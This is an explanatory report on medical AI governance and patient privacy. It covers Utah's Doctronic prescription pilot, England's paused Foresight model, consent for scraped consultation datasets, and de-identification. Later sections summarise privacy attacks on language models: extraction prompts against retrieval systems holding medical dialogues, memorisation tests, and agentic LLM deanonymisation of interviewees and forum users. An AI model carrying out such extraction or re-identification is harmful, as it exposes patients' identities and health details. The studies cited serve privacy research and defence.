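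The objection is sound, partly because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient forgets to mention a recent kidney problem that makes the usual dose dangerous. The AI recommends renewal, the physician reads the same incomplete history and agrees, and the agreement rate rises. Access to the patient's medical records might reveal the problem. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require this access, and weighed it against how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

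That comparison is central to the dispute. The board described the careful assessment that a refill should involve, while Doctronic's proposal to the state claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If the company is right, the AI's questions could be an improvement even though they miss things. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that the AI decides much as another physician would on the same information, but not that the information is sufficient. Finding that out would require following patients who renewed through the AI and comparing them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

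### Where the Utah pilot stands

The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began. By late October 2026 the state had tightened the pilot's requirements but had not suspended it. Under the original plan, Doctronic could move to phase two after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can advance.

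This is a clear improvement, but even if physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

The office has also removed two drugs from the list, the headache medicine butalbital and the heart rhythm drug flecainide. Like a partial clinical hold, this stops some uses and lets the others continue. The state and the board have set up a joint working group on AI, and the state has begun an independent evaluation of the pilot. Officials say the agreement's term ends in October 2026 and that continuing would take a new decision, but they do not say what they decided.

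Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported three new pilots in October, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. For pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats patients, such as one for acne, the state's rules come closer to a stopping rule. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns at once to full review by physicians. A pilot can move beyond full review only if the AI and the physicians agree at least 95% of the time. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that standard, although its 97% would. The state does not list the automatic return to full review among the safeguards for prescription renewals.

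### The Foresight pause in England

Foresight is a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people. The records cover more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. NHS England, which runs England's health service, kept the data and the trained model in its own secure computer system.

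The dispute began soon after the researchers publicised the model in May 2025. Family doctors, known in Britain as GPs, had supplied some of the data for research on Covid-19. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that the data was being used to train an AI model. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that the committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause while its data protection officer carried out a review.

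The doctors' concern about Foresight was whether there was permission to use patients' data in this way. Nobody had claimed that the model had injured a patient or made a dangerous prediction, and no clinic was using it. Kamila Hawthorne, the RCGP's chair, said patients need to trust that nobody will use their data beyond what they have agreed to, and that AI's benefits to patients would suffer without that trust (RCGP, 2025).

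NHS England replied that the researchers had worked under a data sharing agreement, which an advisory group of GPs had reviewed. The privacy campaign group medConfidential disputes that this review covered Foresight. Its complaint to the regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), argues that the advisory group had considered a broader Covid-19 project in 2020 and 2021, before work on Foresight began in 2023, and that published minutes show no discussion of the model. The campaign group is a committed opponent of the project, but this part of its case rests on public records that others can check.

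The complaint also cites minutes showing that, besides suspending Foresight, NHS England decided in June 2025 to end the approval route the project had used and send other pending projects through its ordinary review. medConfidential says the reviewers did not support most of them. If so, the stop resembled the one at Johns Hopkins, because in both cases a complaint about one study exposed a weakness in how an institution approved many others.

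NHS England still listed Foresight as paused in July 2025. In September, in response to a request, the regulator, the ICO (2025), released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. The response does not show what the regulator concluded. The latest account, medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), reports that the researchers have published a preprint about the model but have not submitted the project for approval. It adds that the investigation report does not seem to be public.

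### Who could stop each project, and what would restart it

| | Doctronic in Utah | Foresight in England |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for a stop | 11 of 14 members of the medical licensing board | A joint committee of two doctors' organisations |
| Who decided | The state offices that had authorised the pilot | NHS England, which held the data |
| Main concern | Unsafe renewals, and no consultation with the board | Use of Covid-19 research data for another purpose |
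| Evidence requested | Review by medical professionals; later, independent evidence of safety | Proof that the project had followed data protection rules and approval procedures |
| Result | The state refused, then tightened the conditions | NHS England agreed to pause |
| Condition for resuming | "Further discussion" | The data protection officer's review, and approval if the project is submitted again |

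The doctors who objected could not halt the project themselves in either case. They had to persuade a body that had already allowed it. An outside regulator could have intervened in both cases, but the FDA signalled that it would stay out, and the ICO has not announced a decision on Foresight.

The Utah board asked for a pause without setting a clear test for ending it. A single meeting could have counted as "further discussion", whatever the doctors learned there. The American College of Physicians set a more demanding condition for moving beyond phase one, but did not ask the state to suspend the pilot. Meeting that condition would require data on patient outcomes, and phase one can supply only part of it.

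The questions about Foresight are mostly about who approved the project, for what purpose, and whether the agreements allowed it. NHS England could in principle answer them from documents, without a trial, yet the pause has lasted more than a year. Better predictions would not end the pause, because the objection is not about accuracy.

Stopping also affected patients differently in the two cases. No patient lost care when NHS England paused Foresight, because doctors were not using it, though any benefit to future patients may come later. Suspending Doctronic's service in Utah would have sent people who relied on it back to a clinic or pharmacy for their renewals. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. A few patients might therefore have gone without their medicine, though nobody has measured how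 many.

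## Does posting a consultation in public amount to consent?

Family doctors objected to Foresight because nobody had told them that researchers were training an AI model on their patients' records. Researchers who copy consultations from a website can respond to this kind of objection that anybody can already read the consultations.

Yan and colleagues give this answer in their paper on ReMeDi, where they describe everything on Chunyu as public. The site had already removed patients' names, and the researchers also masked doctors' names and hospital addresses. In the DialMed paper, He and colleagues seem to rely on the same idea when they call the conversations publicly collected.

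### The argument from public access

The argument for using public consultations without permission is that anyone may already read and learn from them. A medical student can read a hundred consultations on Chunyu, take notes and become a better doctor without asking any of the patients. A program that copies those pages learns from the same words, only faster. Historians quote old letters to newspapers on similar grounds. If researchers reveal nothing that was hidden, they seem to take nothing from the patients, so they should not need permission.

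Posting a consultation in public does not alone amount to consent to research. To consent, a person has to know roughly what the researchers will do and have a chance to refuse. Someone who posts a question to a doctor has agreed that the doctor may read it and, if the site made this clear, that strangers may too. They have not thereby agreed that strangers may copy it into a permanent file and distribute that file. The fact that a consultation is public can still be used to argue that researchers don't need consent, and the real dispute is about whether they do.

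### The norms of the setting

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that sorting information into public and private misses much of what people care about. People share information in a particular setting, which has norms about who may pass it on and to whom. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a test result with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. Nissenbaum calls respect for these norms contextual integrity.

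Nissenbaum's later book, *Privacy in Context* (2010), describes any flow of information by five features: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is passed on. Researchers who change one of these may break a norm even if the information was never secret. Nissenbaum thinks breaking a norm can be justified if the new use serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did.

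The *Dataset Card for MedDialog* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, describes the dataset and includes a sample conversation from Haodf. In it, a parent writes about a 22-month-old with a swelling in the groin that appears when the child cries. A private clinic has called it a hernia, and the parent asks whether it could heal without surgery and how risky an operation would be. The doctor replies that an earlier ultrasound report is unclear, suggests that the swelling may be a collection of fluid instead, and offers to repeat the scan.

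| | On Haodf | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is about | The child, and to some extent the parent and the doctor | The same people |
| Who passes it on | The parent, the doctor and the website | Researchers who copied the page |
| Who receives it | The doctor and visitors to the site | Anyone who downloads the file |
| What it contains | Age, symptoms, earlier diagnosis and advice | The same details, with a link to the original page |
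| On what terms | To get advice for the child, and to inform other patients | To build or test software, for as long as copies exist |

The recipients and the terms have changed, so by Nissenbaum's test the researchers need to justify the new use. They can reply that the page was partly meant to help other families, and that a good medical AI system would help more of them. This is a better defence than saying the page was public, because it is based on the purpose of the setting. But it covers only uses that serve patients, and an advertiser could use the same file to learn how worried parents write.

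The child has the strongest complaint because the child posted nothing. Parents normally decide about a small child's medical care, which includes asking a doctor for help. But giving intimate details to a permanent dataset does nothing for the child's care, so the parent's authority over treatment does not obviously extend to it. The conversation is in the dataset's 2020 file, so the child would be about eight now.

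The record also shows the doctor questioning another hospital's report. Doctors can expect more scrutiny of their professional advice than patients can of their illnesses, and research that finds bad advice may protect people. But a doctor who answered one parent did not agree to have that answer used as a reference answer for an AI system. Yan and colleagues masked doctors' names, but a link to the original page, like the one in the MedDialog sample, can still identify the doctor.

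### "Already public"

Michael Zimmer, who studies internet ethics, examined an earlier dispute in *"But the Data Is Already Public"* (2010). In 2008, researchers at Harvard released data from the Facebook profiles of an entire class of college students. One of the researchers defended the release partly by arguing that the information was already on Facebook.

Zimmer pointed out that the assistants who collected the profiles belonged to the same university network as the students. They may therefore have seen pages that the students had hidden from outsiders. Zimmer also argued that the students could have grounds to complain even if nobody used the data to hurt them, because taking personal details out of their intended setting and collecting them for strangers to study can offend a person's dignity.

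The point about access does not apply to a consultation that anyone could open without an account, but the point about dignity is stronger, since a child's groin swelling is more intimate than a student's taste in films. A critic can reply that dignity is too vague to weigh against a medical benefit, and that the parent might not mind. Whether the parent has a reasonable complaint depends partly on what the website said would happen to the question.

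### What the websites told patients

On Haodf, the doctor decided whether a consultation stayed public. Dang, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied 19,456 of the site's doctors between January 2008 and April 2016 in *Privacy Protection in Online Health Communities*. Haodf showed consultations to every visitor by default but omitted the patient's name. A doctor could hide a consultation, leaving only its topic visible, but few did. Doctors hid an average of 0.133 consultations each, and none hid more than 23.

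A public page from those years is therefore weak evidence of what the patient wanted. In most cases it shows only that the doctor kept the default setting, perhaps without thinking about it. When interviewers for *Telehealth Care Through Internet Hospitals in China* asked doctors about new challenges in online care, only one mentioned risks to patients' privacy, while many worried about their own. The question was open-ended, so the others may have cared about patients' privacy without mentioning it.

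Patients seem to have cared about privacy. Dang and colleagues found that doctors who used the privacy setting later had more consultations, and that the effect was stronger for stigmatized diseases. Fewer people then seemed to learn from those doctors' past consultations, although the evidence for that is weaker. The study was not randomized, and doctors who protect privacy may attract patients for other reasons. But the results suggest that open records are useful to other patients, and that some patients would prefer their own consultations not be public.

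It is harder to tell what patients on Chunyu agreed to. When Yan and colleagues describe how they collected the data, they do not say whether patients could keep a consultation off the site.

The MedDialog card also lists HealthTap, an American service, as a source of English conversations. HealthTap tells users in *Privacy and Secure Sharing* that "only you know who you are" and that the community will benefit by learning from their questions. A reader would expect strangers to see the question, but would probably take "community" to mean other patients and doctors. In *How do I ask an anonymous question?*, the company advises people to use a more private setting, such as a video visit, if they want a diagnosis or advice on medication, which is the kind of question DialMed consists of.

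Websites can also publish less. *Quality and Dependability of ChatGPT and DingXiangYuan Forums for Remote Orthopedic Consultations* describes a Chinese service, Doctor DingXiang, that hides patients' usernames, pictures and test results from other visitors and displays only about 100 consultations for each disease. Patients can still read plenty about a disease, but there are far too few consultations for a dataset like MedDialog. Researchers could still use the site on a small scale, as the study's team did when it began with 800 cases and kept 82 that met its criteria.

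### Terms that forbid scraping

Two of the websites scraped to build MedDialog prohibit scraping, according to the terms reproduced on its Hugging Face dataset card. HealthCareMagic's terms, last updated in August 2012, ban scraping "for commercial or any other purpose". iCliniq's terms are nearly identical and specifically cover the questions that users submit.

The iCliniq version dates from April 2022, two years after the first MedDialog preprint, so it does not prove that the ban was in force when the team collected the data. HealthCareMagic's version is old enough to do so, but some of the English conversations date back to 2008, before that version.

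Breaking a website's terms may wrong the website without wronging the patient. Suppose a patient copies her own consultation from iCliniq and gives it to a researcher. She may have broken the terms, but nobody has wronged her. Users can also have a complaint when no one has broken any terms. If a website sells their questions to an AI company under a valid contract and they find out from the news, they have the same complaint as if a stranger had scraped the site. Reddit made similar deals in 2024, giving Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts.

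A ban on scraping may exist mainly to protect the company's business. It could even work against patients' interests, for example if it stopped researchers from checking whether a site's doctors give dangerous advice. But a researcher who ignores the ban can wrong patients as well as the company, because a patient who reads that nobody may copy the site's questions has a reason to expect that nobody will. Few patients read the terms, so this adds only a little to the patients' complaint.

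### What users think

Surveys and interviews with users of other platforms give some idea of what people expect. Bond, Ahmed and colleagues (2013), in *The Conceptual and Practical Ethical Dilemmas of Using Health Discussion Board Posts as Research Data*, interviewed 26 people with diabetes who used British discussion boards. The interviewees agreed that their posts were in the public domain and that researchers could freely use them in aggregate, and they saw such research as a way for patients to be heard. They disagreed about whether researchers should ask permission before quoting someone.

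Most larger surveys have been about Twitter. Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2017) surveyed 564 British users for *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research*. About 80% would expect researchers to ask before publishing their posts, and about 90% would want to stay anonymous. Fiesler and Proferes surveyed 268 users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Most did not know that researchers used public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without permission, though their answers varied with the kind of study.

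People who want to be asked for consent may well give it. Padrez, Ungar and colleagues (2016), in *Linking Social Media and Medical Record Data*, approached patients in an American emergency department. Of 1,432 participants who used Facebook or Twitter, 71% agreed to share their posts for comparison with their medical records. These were cooperative people, however, since about half of the patients approached had declined to join the study.

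The diabetes patients' distinction between aggregate use and quotation creates a problem for projects like DialMed. Training a model on thousands of conversations looks like aggregate use, but publishing the dataset means quoting every patient at length, which is the step people most want a say in. A team could keep the text private and release only its results, though this would make the work harder to check.

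All of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and findings about tweets may not apply to medical consultations. People may also feel differently about having their words used to train a language model, and researchers could easily survey them about it.

### Is there a duty to share?

Some ethicists argue that patients owe their data to one another, which could justify going ahead without consent even if public access does not. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, examines three versions of this argument as applied to hospital records and finds all three inadequate.

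One argument for a duty to share medical records is based on the duty to help at an accident. If people must save a life when they easily can, and medical AI saves lives, then they must supply the data it needs. Müller replies that sharing a record does not itself save anyone. A doctor or a program does that later, perhaps with a tool trained on the record. Society may owe its members good emergency medicine, but a citizen could contribute in other ways, such as paying taxes or giving blood.

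Another version of the argument is that the risks are low and the benefits high. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, cited by Müller, estimate that about 0.02% of people in the United States suffered a breach of their health data between 2009 and 2016, compared with a 0.7% risk of injury in traffic in 2009. They conclude that researchers should be able to use at least low-risk datasets without asking for consent. Müller objects that such averages do not show which people are at risk or how badly a breach would hurt them. For example, a breach that reveals a sore throat counts the same as one that reveals a psychosis.

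In the remaining version, health records are partly public property because taxes and shared insurance contributions pay for the care that produces them. Even if this reasoning works for hospital records, it fits consultation data poorly because the patient wrote much of the text and a private company often runs the website.

Requiring consent can also harm other patients. Müller cites a review by Kho and colleagues, which found that some social groups are more willing than others to agree to research. A system that learns only from volunteers may work less well for everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a website's patients are elderly, and that 40% of them would opt in to research, compared with 80% of younger patients. The elderly would make up only 11% of the resulting dataset. If the researchers instead included everyone who did not object, and 10% of elderly and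 5% of younger patients objected, the elderly share would be 19%, close to their actual 20%.

This is a serious argument against requiring everyone to opt in, but skipping consent doesn't make a scraped dataset representative. People who type their symptoms into a website differ from people who phone a clinic or go without care. Elderly patients, for example, may rarely use the site, in which case even a copy of every page would include few of them.

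Asking patients for consent may also be impractical or impossible. MedDialog has more than three million conversations, some from accounts that their owners probably abandoned years ago. If a site removes names before publishing, researchers cannot contact the patients directly, but the site's operators can. An assessment of how difficult it is to ask should therefore include the option of having the operators pass on a message.

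Even if patients have a duty to share their data, it does not follow that researchers may take it without consent. Many people think the rich should give to charity, but few think charities may take the money without permission. Governments can tax the rich, under laws that specify how much they may take and what for. A health service that collects records under published rules resembles a government in this respect, but a research team that scrapes public conversations does not.

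A duty to share would also come with conditions. If it is justified by public benefit and low risk, researchers have to aim to benefit the public and keep the data secure. Because anyone can download DialMed, He and colleagues cannot ensure either. Müller concludes that there is a responsibility, which is weaker than a duty, to share certain kinds of data, under certain conditions, for certain kinds of medical AI. The argument supports a secure dataset with named users and a stated purpose much better than it supports an open download.

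### Notice and a chance to refuse

In *RedHOT*, Wadhwa, Khetan and colleagues (2022) took a middle course between asking every poster for permission and asking none. They collected about 22,000 posts from Reddit forums on 24 conditions, including lupus, bulimia and psychosis. Paid workers marked the questions, personal experiences and medical claims in each post. The researchers aimed to help moderators spot doubtful claims and find clinical trials relevant to those claims.

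The team's ethics review board had advised that collecting and labelling the posts was not research on human subjects. The team still messaged every user in the dataset to explain the planned release and offer to leave them out. They released their labels without the posts, along with a script that downloads each post from Reddit when another researcher runs it. The script cannot fetch posts that users have deleted by then. After reviewers at the conference warned that some uses of the data could be sensitive, the team also began requiring researchers to declare that their own review board had approved their plans.

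This gave the users much more than the DialMed patients got, and it shows that researchers can notify the people in a fairly large dataset. It was possible partly because Reddit shows usernames, which let researchers contact users but also expose them to strangers.

An opt-out still counts silence as agreement. Many people use a throwaway account to ask about an embarrassing illness and never log in again, so they would not have seen the opt-out message. Others may ignore it as spam. A low refusal rate would therefore be poor evidence that users approved. The *Observer* reported in August 2021 that more than a million people in England had opted out of sharing their health data in a single month, after publicity about a plan to collect family doctors' records. Many could have opted out earlier but presumably had not known there was anything to refuse.

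The declaration about review boards is also weak. Researchers certify themselves, and a board that considers public posts outside its responsibility will approve almost any study or decline to review it. The script makes results harder to compare, because two teams that run it in different years will get slightly different datasets.

### What happens to the promise of removal

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used RedHOT in *Decide less, communicate more*, a study of medical fact-checking. They gave medical experts 20 claims from the dataset and asked them to judge each against published trials. The experts often disagreed, partly because they could not tell what the poster had meant. They needed the whole post to make sense of a claim.

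Joseph and colleagues then released the posts from their study directly, naming the forum but omitting usernames. They justify this by citing the notice and opt-out that Wadhwa and colleagues had offered, and the fact that the posts had been public for at least a year. Byron Wallace worked on both papers.

This reasoning relies on RedHOT's protections, but the later release removes one of them. Wadhwa and colleagues said that users who deleted a post would effectively leave the dataset. That is still true of RedHOT's own script, but deleting a post does not remove copies in the later release. Leaving a post public for a year also does not show that a user has accepted permanent publication. The option to delete exists so that people can change their minds, perhaps when they apply for a job or when a child grows up.

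Some copies were out of reach even before the second release:

| Where the words are | What happens if the user deletes the post |
|---|---|
| RedHOT's download script | Later downloads leave it out |
| A copy that someone downloaded earlier | It stays until the holder removes it |
| A model that has already learned from it | The model does not change |
| The posts released by Joseph and colleagues | They stay in the release |
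| Examples printed in either paper | They stay in print |

The harm is probably small, since the study involved only 20 claims, and other researchers need the posts to check the experts' judgements. But the small number also makes it harder to excuse not asking for consent. The work involved is a good reason not to ask millions of patients, but the team could have spent an afternoon writing to the people behind the 20 posts, then left out any who objected and paraphrased the posts of those who did not reply.

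A promise of removal is worth making if researchers describe it accurately. They can tell users that deleting a post will keep it out of future downloads but won't erase existing copies or cause models to be retrained. They can also require anyone who downloads the data to check regularly for deleted posts and not to release any of it directly, so that the same restrictions apply to later studies that use the data.

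Consultation websites could do better than any of these teams because they are in contact with patients before there is anything to remove. At the end of a consultation, Haodf or Chunyu could ask separately whether other patients may read it and whether researchers may use it. The parent who wrote about the hernia could then have allowed one use without the other.

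## Does removing names protect the patients?

Removing names keeps a casual reader from recognising a patient, but it gives much less protection against someone who already knows a little about the patient or is willing to search. The makers of the consultation datasets looked mainly for direct identifiers, which are details such as a name or telephone number that can identify a person on their own.

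### What the dataset makers removed

In DialMed, He and colleagues processed usernames, but they do not say which other personal details they processed or describe any check of the result. In the sample conversation near the start of their paper, the patient states their gender and age.

Liu and colleagues checked MedDG more thoroughly. They wrote search patterns for ages, telephone numbers and addresses, reviewed the matches by hand, and asked their annotators to report anything private. They found no private details and concluded that the risk was very low. But people annotated only 1,000 of the 17,864 conversations. Even if those 1,000 are typical and the annotators missed nothing, up to 0.3% of the rest, or about 50 conversations, could contain a private detail. Search patterns can cover every conversation, but they find only the kinds of detail their author expected. A pattern for telephone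 numbers would miss a patient's remark that she is the only chemistry teacher at a village school.

The result for ages is also odd, because DialMed's patients used the same website as MedDG's and some gave their ages. Either MedDG's patients rarely gave theirs, or the checkers did not count an age as private.

In ReMeDi, Yan and colleagues went further and masked hospital addresses as well as doctors' names. This helps because a hospital's address usually reveals roughly where the patient lives.

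MedDialog's raw files keep the web address of each consultation. If the page is still online, anyone with the record can open it and read any details that masking would have removed. The raw files on Hugging Face hold about 1.9 million Chinese conversations and 230,000 English ones. A processed version leaves out the addresses. Nobody has filled in the dataset card's section on personal and sensitive information.

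Deleting the web address does not fully hide the source, because an ordinary search for a distinctive sentence can still find it. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes this problem for court cases and patient records. The problem affects any dataset copied word for word from pages that remain public.

Masking software also misses some names. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), a model trained on one collection of medical records found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A tool's score on hospital notes is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on patients' own messages.

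### How ordinary details narrow the search

Removing every direct identifier still leaves quasi-identifiers, which are details such as age, town or a rare disease that do not name a person but narrow the search. For example, if a woman asks a doctor online about a long-term condition and mentions her age and city, those details can help identify her even after her name is removed.

| What a reader knows about her | People who fit |
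|---|---|
| She lives in a city of one million | 1,000,000 |
| She is a woman (half of residents) | 500,000 |
| She is 34 (1.4% of the women) | 7,000 |
| She has the condition (1 person in 1,000) | 7 |
| She lives in a particular district (one of ten equal districts) | 0.7 |

The last figure is an average. Since the writer herself certainly fits the description, the figure is best read as the expected number of other people who fit it. On that reading, there is about a 50% chance that the description fits only her.

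Multiplying the shares assumes that the details are independent, so that the condition is equally common in every district and as common among 34-year-old women as among everyone else. This is rarely true of illnesses. If the condition were five times as common among women her age, 35 people in the city would fit the description. If it mainly affected the elderly, she might be the only one.

Privacy researchers call a dataset k-anonymous if at least k people share each combination of quasi-identifiers that appears in it. Someone guessing among k people has a one in k chance of being right, which is about 14% for a group of seven. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner that uses a risk threshold of 0.09, or about 1 in 11. The woman's post would exceed that risk threshold even without her district.

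The measure works best on tables, where a researcher can list the columns that an outsider might know. In free text, almost any remark can serve as a quasi-identifier. If the woman's post mentions an operation in March, a colleague who knows she took sick leave that month can pick her out from among seven people.

Details about a patient also accumulate during a consultation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, simulated a small language model inside a hospital that consulted a larger outside model about emergency patients. The outside model could request more information. In 74% of cases, the medical facts in the messages alone narrowed the patient to ten or fewer of 205,504 people. After the researchers linked each patient's visits, this was true of at least 91% of patients.

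These figures apply to an attacker who has the hospital's own records, which few outsiders have. But a doctor on a consultation website also asks follow-up questions, and each answer can shrink the group of people the patient could be.

### Re-identification by language models

Re-identification means working out who a de-identified or pseudonymous record is about. With free text, this used to take a skilled person hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can do it. The paper reports recall, the share of people the system correctly identified, and precision, the share of its identifications that were right.

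| Task | People to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the real name behind an account on Hacker News, a technology forum, using web search | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Match a LinkedIn profile to one of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Match Reddit users across different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Match two sets of a Reddit user's posts, written at least a year apart | 5,000 | About 33% | 99% |

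In the LinkedIn test, an older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1% of people at the same precision. The web searches in the first test cost $1 to $4 per person, so an attacker no longer needs a special reason to target a particular person.

The recall figures probably overstate the danger to people who are trying to hide. The Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles on their own pages, and the researchers removed the links for the test. In the Reddit tests, both sets of posts came from one account, but someone with two accounts may write differently on each.

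In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic released redacted interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. In 24 of them the scientist discussed published work, and Li traced 6 of the 24 to specific publications. Some were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

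Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the same interviews, and judged that they had identified 9 correctly and 2 incorrectly. Both teams checked their matches by comparing the details themselves, so neither count is certain.

Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This view of masking is more realistic than the MedDG paper's, but participants need to hear it before they speak.

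### Do these results apply to a single medical post?

These results apply only partly to consultations, which contain much less text. A conversation in ReMeDi averages about 300 Chinese characters, or roughly 200 English words, including the doctor's. The Reddit profiles could draw on hundreds of comments. In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A rare disease probably makes a person easier to identify than a popular film does, but the study did not test this.

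An attacker also needs something to match the post against. Scientists can be matched to their published papers and professionals to their LinkedIn profiles, but there is no public list of people with duodenal ulcers. The patients most at risk are those who have also written about their illness under their own name, perhaps on a fundraising page. Others are at risk from people who have private information about them, such as a relative, an employer or an insurer.

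Posts from Reddit are more exposed than those from Chunyu. Even if a dataset omits the username, searching for the text may lead to the original thread, where a reader can see the account and everything else it has posted. In that case, the results for whole profiles are relevant too. The risk is much lower for a patient who used a new account for one question than for one who has used the same account for ten years.

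In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at a New York hospital, which software had de-identified. They trained a language model to guess six facts about each patient from the notes, including sex, neighbourhood and type of insurance, then picked a random patient who matched the guesses. At best, this found the right person 0.34% of the time (about once in 300 attempts), compared with at most 0.0091% for always guessing the most common answers.

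The researchers assumed that the attacker had a database of every patient, which makes the task easier. But the model was BERT, from 2018, and the attacker did not use personal knowledge or rare details in the notes, so a stronger attack could exceed the 0.34% rate. The researchers also apply this rate to the whole urban population of the United States and warn that more than 800,000 people could be exposed. That estimate does not follow, because a larger database would contain more people who match each set of guesses.

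The test of what the notes reveal about where patients live is more convincing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.83 with the full notes, 0.78 with the masked notes, and 0.59 with the diagnosis alone. Most of the clues were therefore in text that masking does not remove.

### Models that repeat their source text

A language model can also reveal patients' information to people who never see the dataset, because it can memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them, especially passages that occur many times.

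Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model on 378,035 notes from American family practices, with patients' names left in. They prompted it to write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of information. When the prompt contained only facts such as age, occupation and marital status, the model copied very little and was no better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses, and adding the patient's name made little difference.

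The results changed when the prompt included the details of an appointment: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. A family member could get all of these from an appointment reminder. Almost 96% of the notes generated from these prompts contained text copied from that patient's records. The notes separated patients who had had an abortion from those who had not with a score of 0.91, and the score for HIV was 0.82, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

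About 36% of the copied text was standard template wording, which reveals little about anyone. The researchers had also chosen patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and nearly all of them had several recorded visits, so the same facts could appear repeatedly in the training data. A typical consultation dataset gives a model fewer chances to memorise facts about a patient, and it contains no names to use as prompts.

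In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) tested a model trained on MedDialog conversations that software had masked. Six methods of detecting whether a conversation had been in the training data scored between 0.52 and 0.55, barely above chance. Bhujel also planted 25 artificial strings in the data, and the model reproduced none of them. These results are reassuring, but the training was brief and adjusted only a small part of the model. Longer training might cause more memorisation.

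Once a model has memorised something, further training may not remove it. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that a medical model kept about 70% of its memorised text after further training for a new task. That text came from clinical guidelines and research abstracts, but there is no obvious reason patients' words would be easier to erase.

Retrieval systems carry a more direct risk. They store the source text and give a language model passages related to a question to use in its answer. *The Good and The Bad* (2024) loaded 200,000 conversations from HealthCareMagic, one of the websites behind MedDialog, into such a system and found it highly vulnerable to prompts designed to extract the conversations.

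Later work has reduced this leakage but not ended it. In *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025), changing how a model picks its words lowered the count of repeated source text from 264 to 127 with one model and from 235 to 168 with another. In *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (2025), new instructions to the model cut the share of private information in its output on medical dialogues from 48% to 9%.

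A retrieval system has one advantage over a trained model. If a patient objects, the operator can delete the conversation from the store so that the system can no longer look it up.

### What the defences cost

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) compared several defences on the same American medical exam questions, each of which describes a patient. They measured how much of a description someone could recover after learning three facts from it, and how often a language model could still answer the question.

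One of the defences was differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record by adding random noise during training.

| What the researchers did to the description | Information still recoverable | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 69% |
| Masked it with a commercial tool | 74% | 67% |
| Removed personal details and paraphrased the rest | 67% | 67% |
| Rewrote it repeatedly to hide personal attributes | 47% | 62% |
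| Replaced it with a synthetic description | 48% | 61% |
| Replaced it with a synthetic description, using weak differential privacy | 10% | 42% |
| Removed it entirely | – | 44% |

The 74% estimates how much a person would learn after finding what seems to be the right record, not how many patients could be identified. The measure counts every surviving medical fact as a leak, and descriptions in exam questions have few names or addresses for a tool to remove. But the right record was often easy to find. Three facts picked at random led to it 92% of the time before masking and 79% afterwards.

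**Stronger masking** can remove some details with almost no loss of useful information. Changing "34" to "in her thirties" would increase the number of matching people in the invented city from 7 to about 70, and the doctor's advice would probably be the same. Wang and colleagues trained their hospital model to withhold details the outside model did not need. The share of patients whom the messages narrowed to a group of ten or fewer people fell from 74% to zero, and the model's answers became more accurate.

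Other details are what make the data useful. A system that recommends drugs needs data on whether the patient is a child or is pregnant, and it cannot be trained to handle a rare disease using conversations that hide the disease. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) notes, for example, that a named hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child with cancer, even after masking has removed all the standard identifiers. Masking can also introduce errors. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that it can change clinically relevant facts, and that language models used for masking sometimes insert made-up text.

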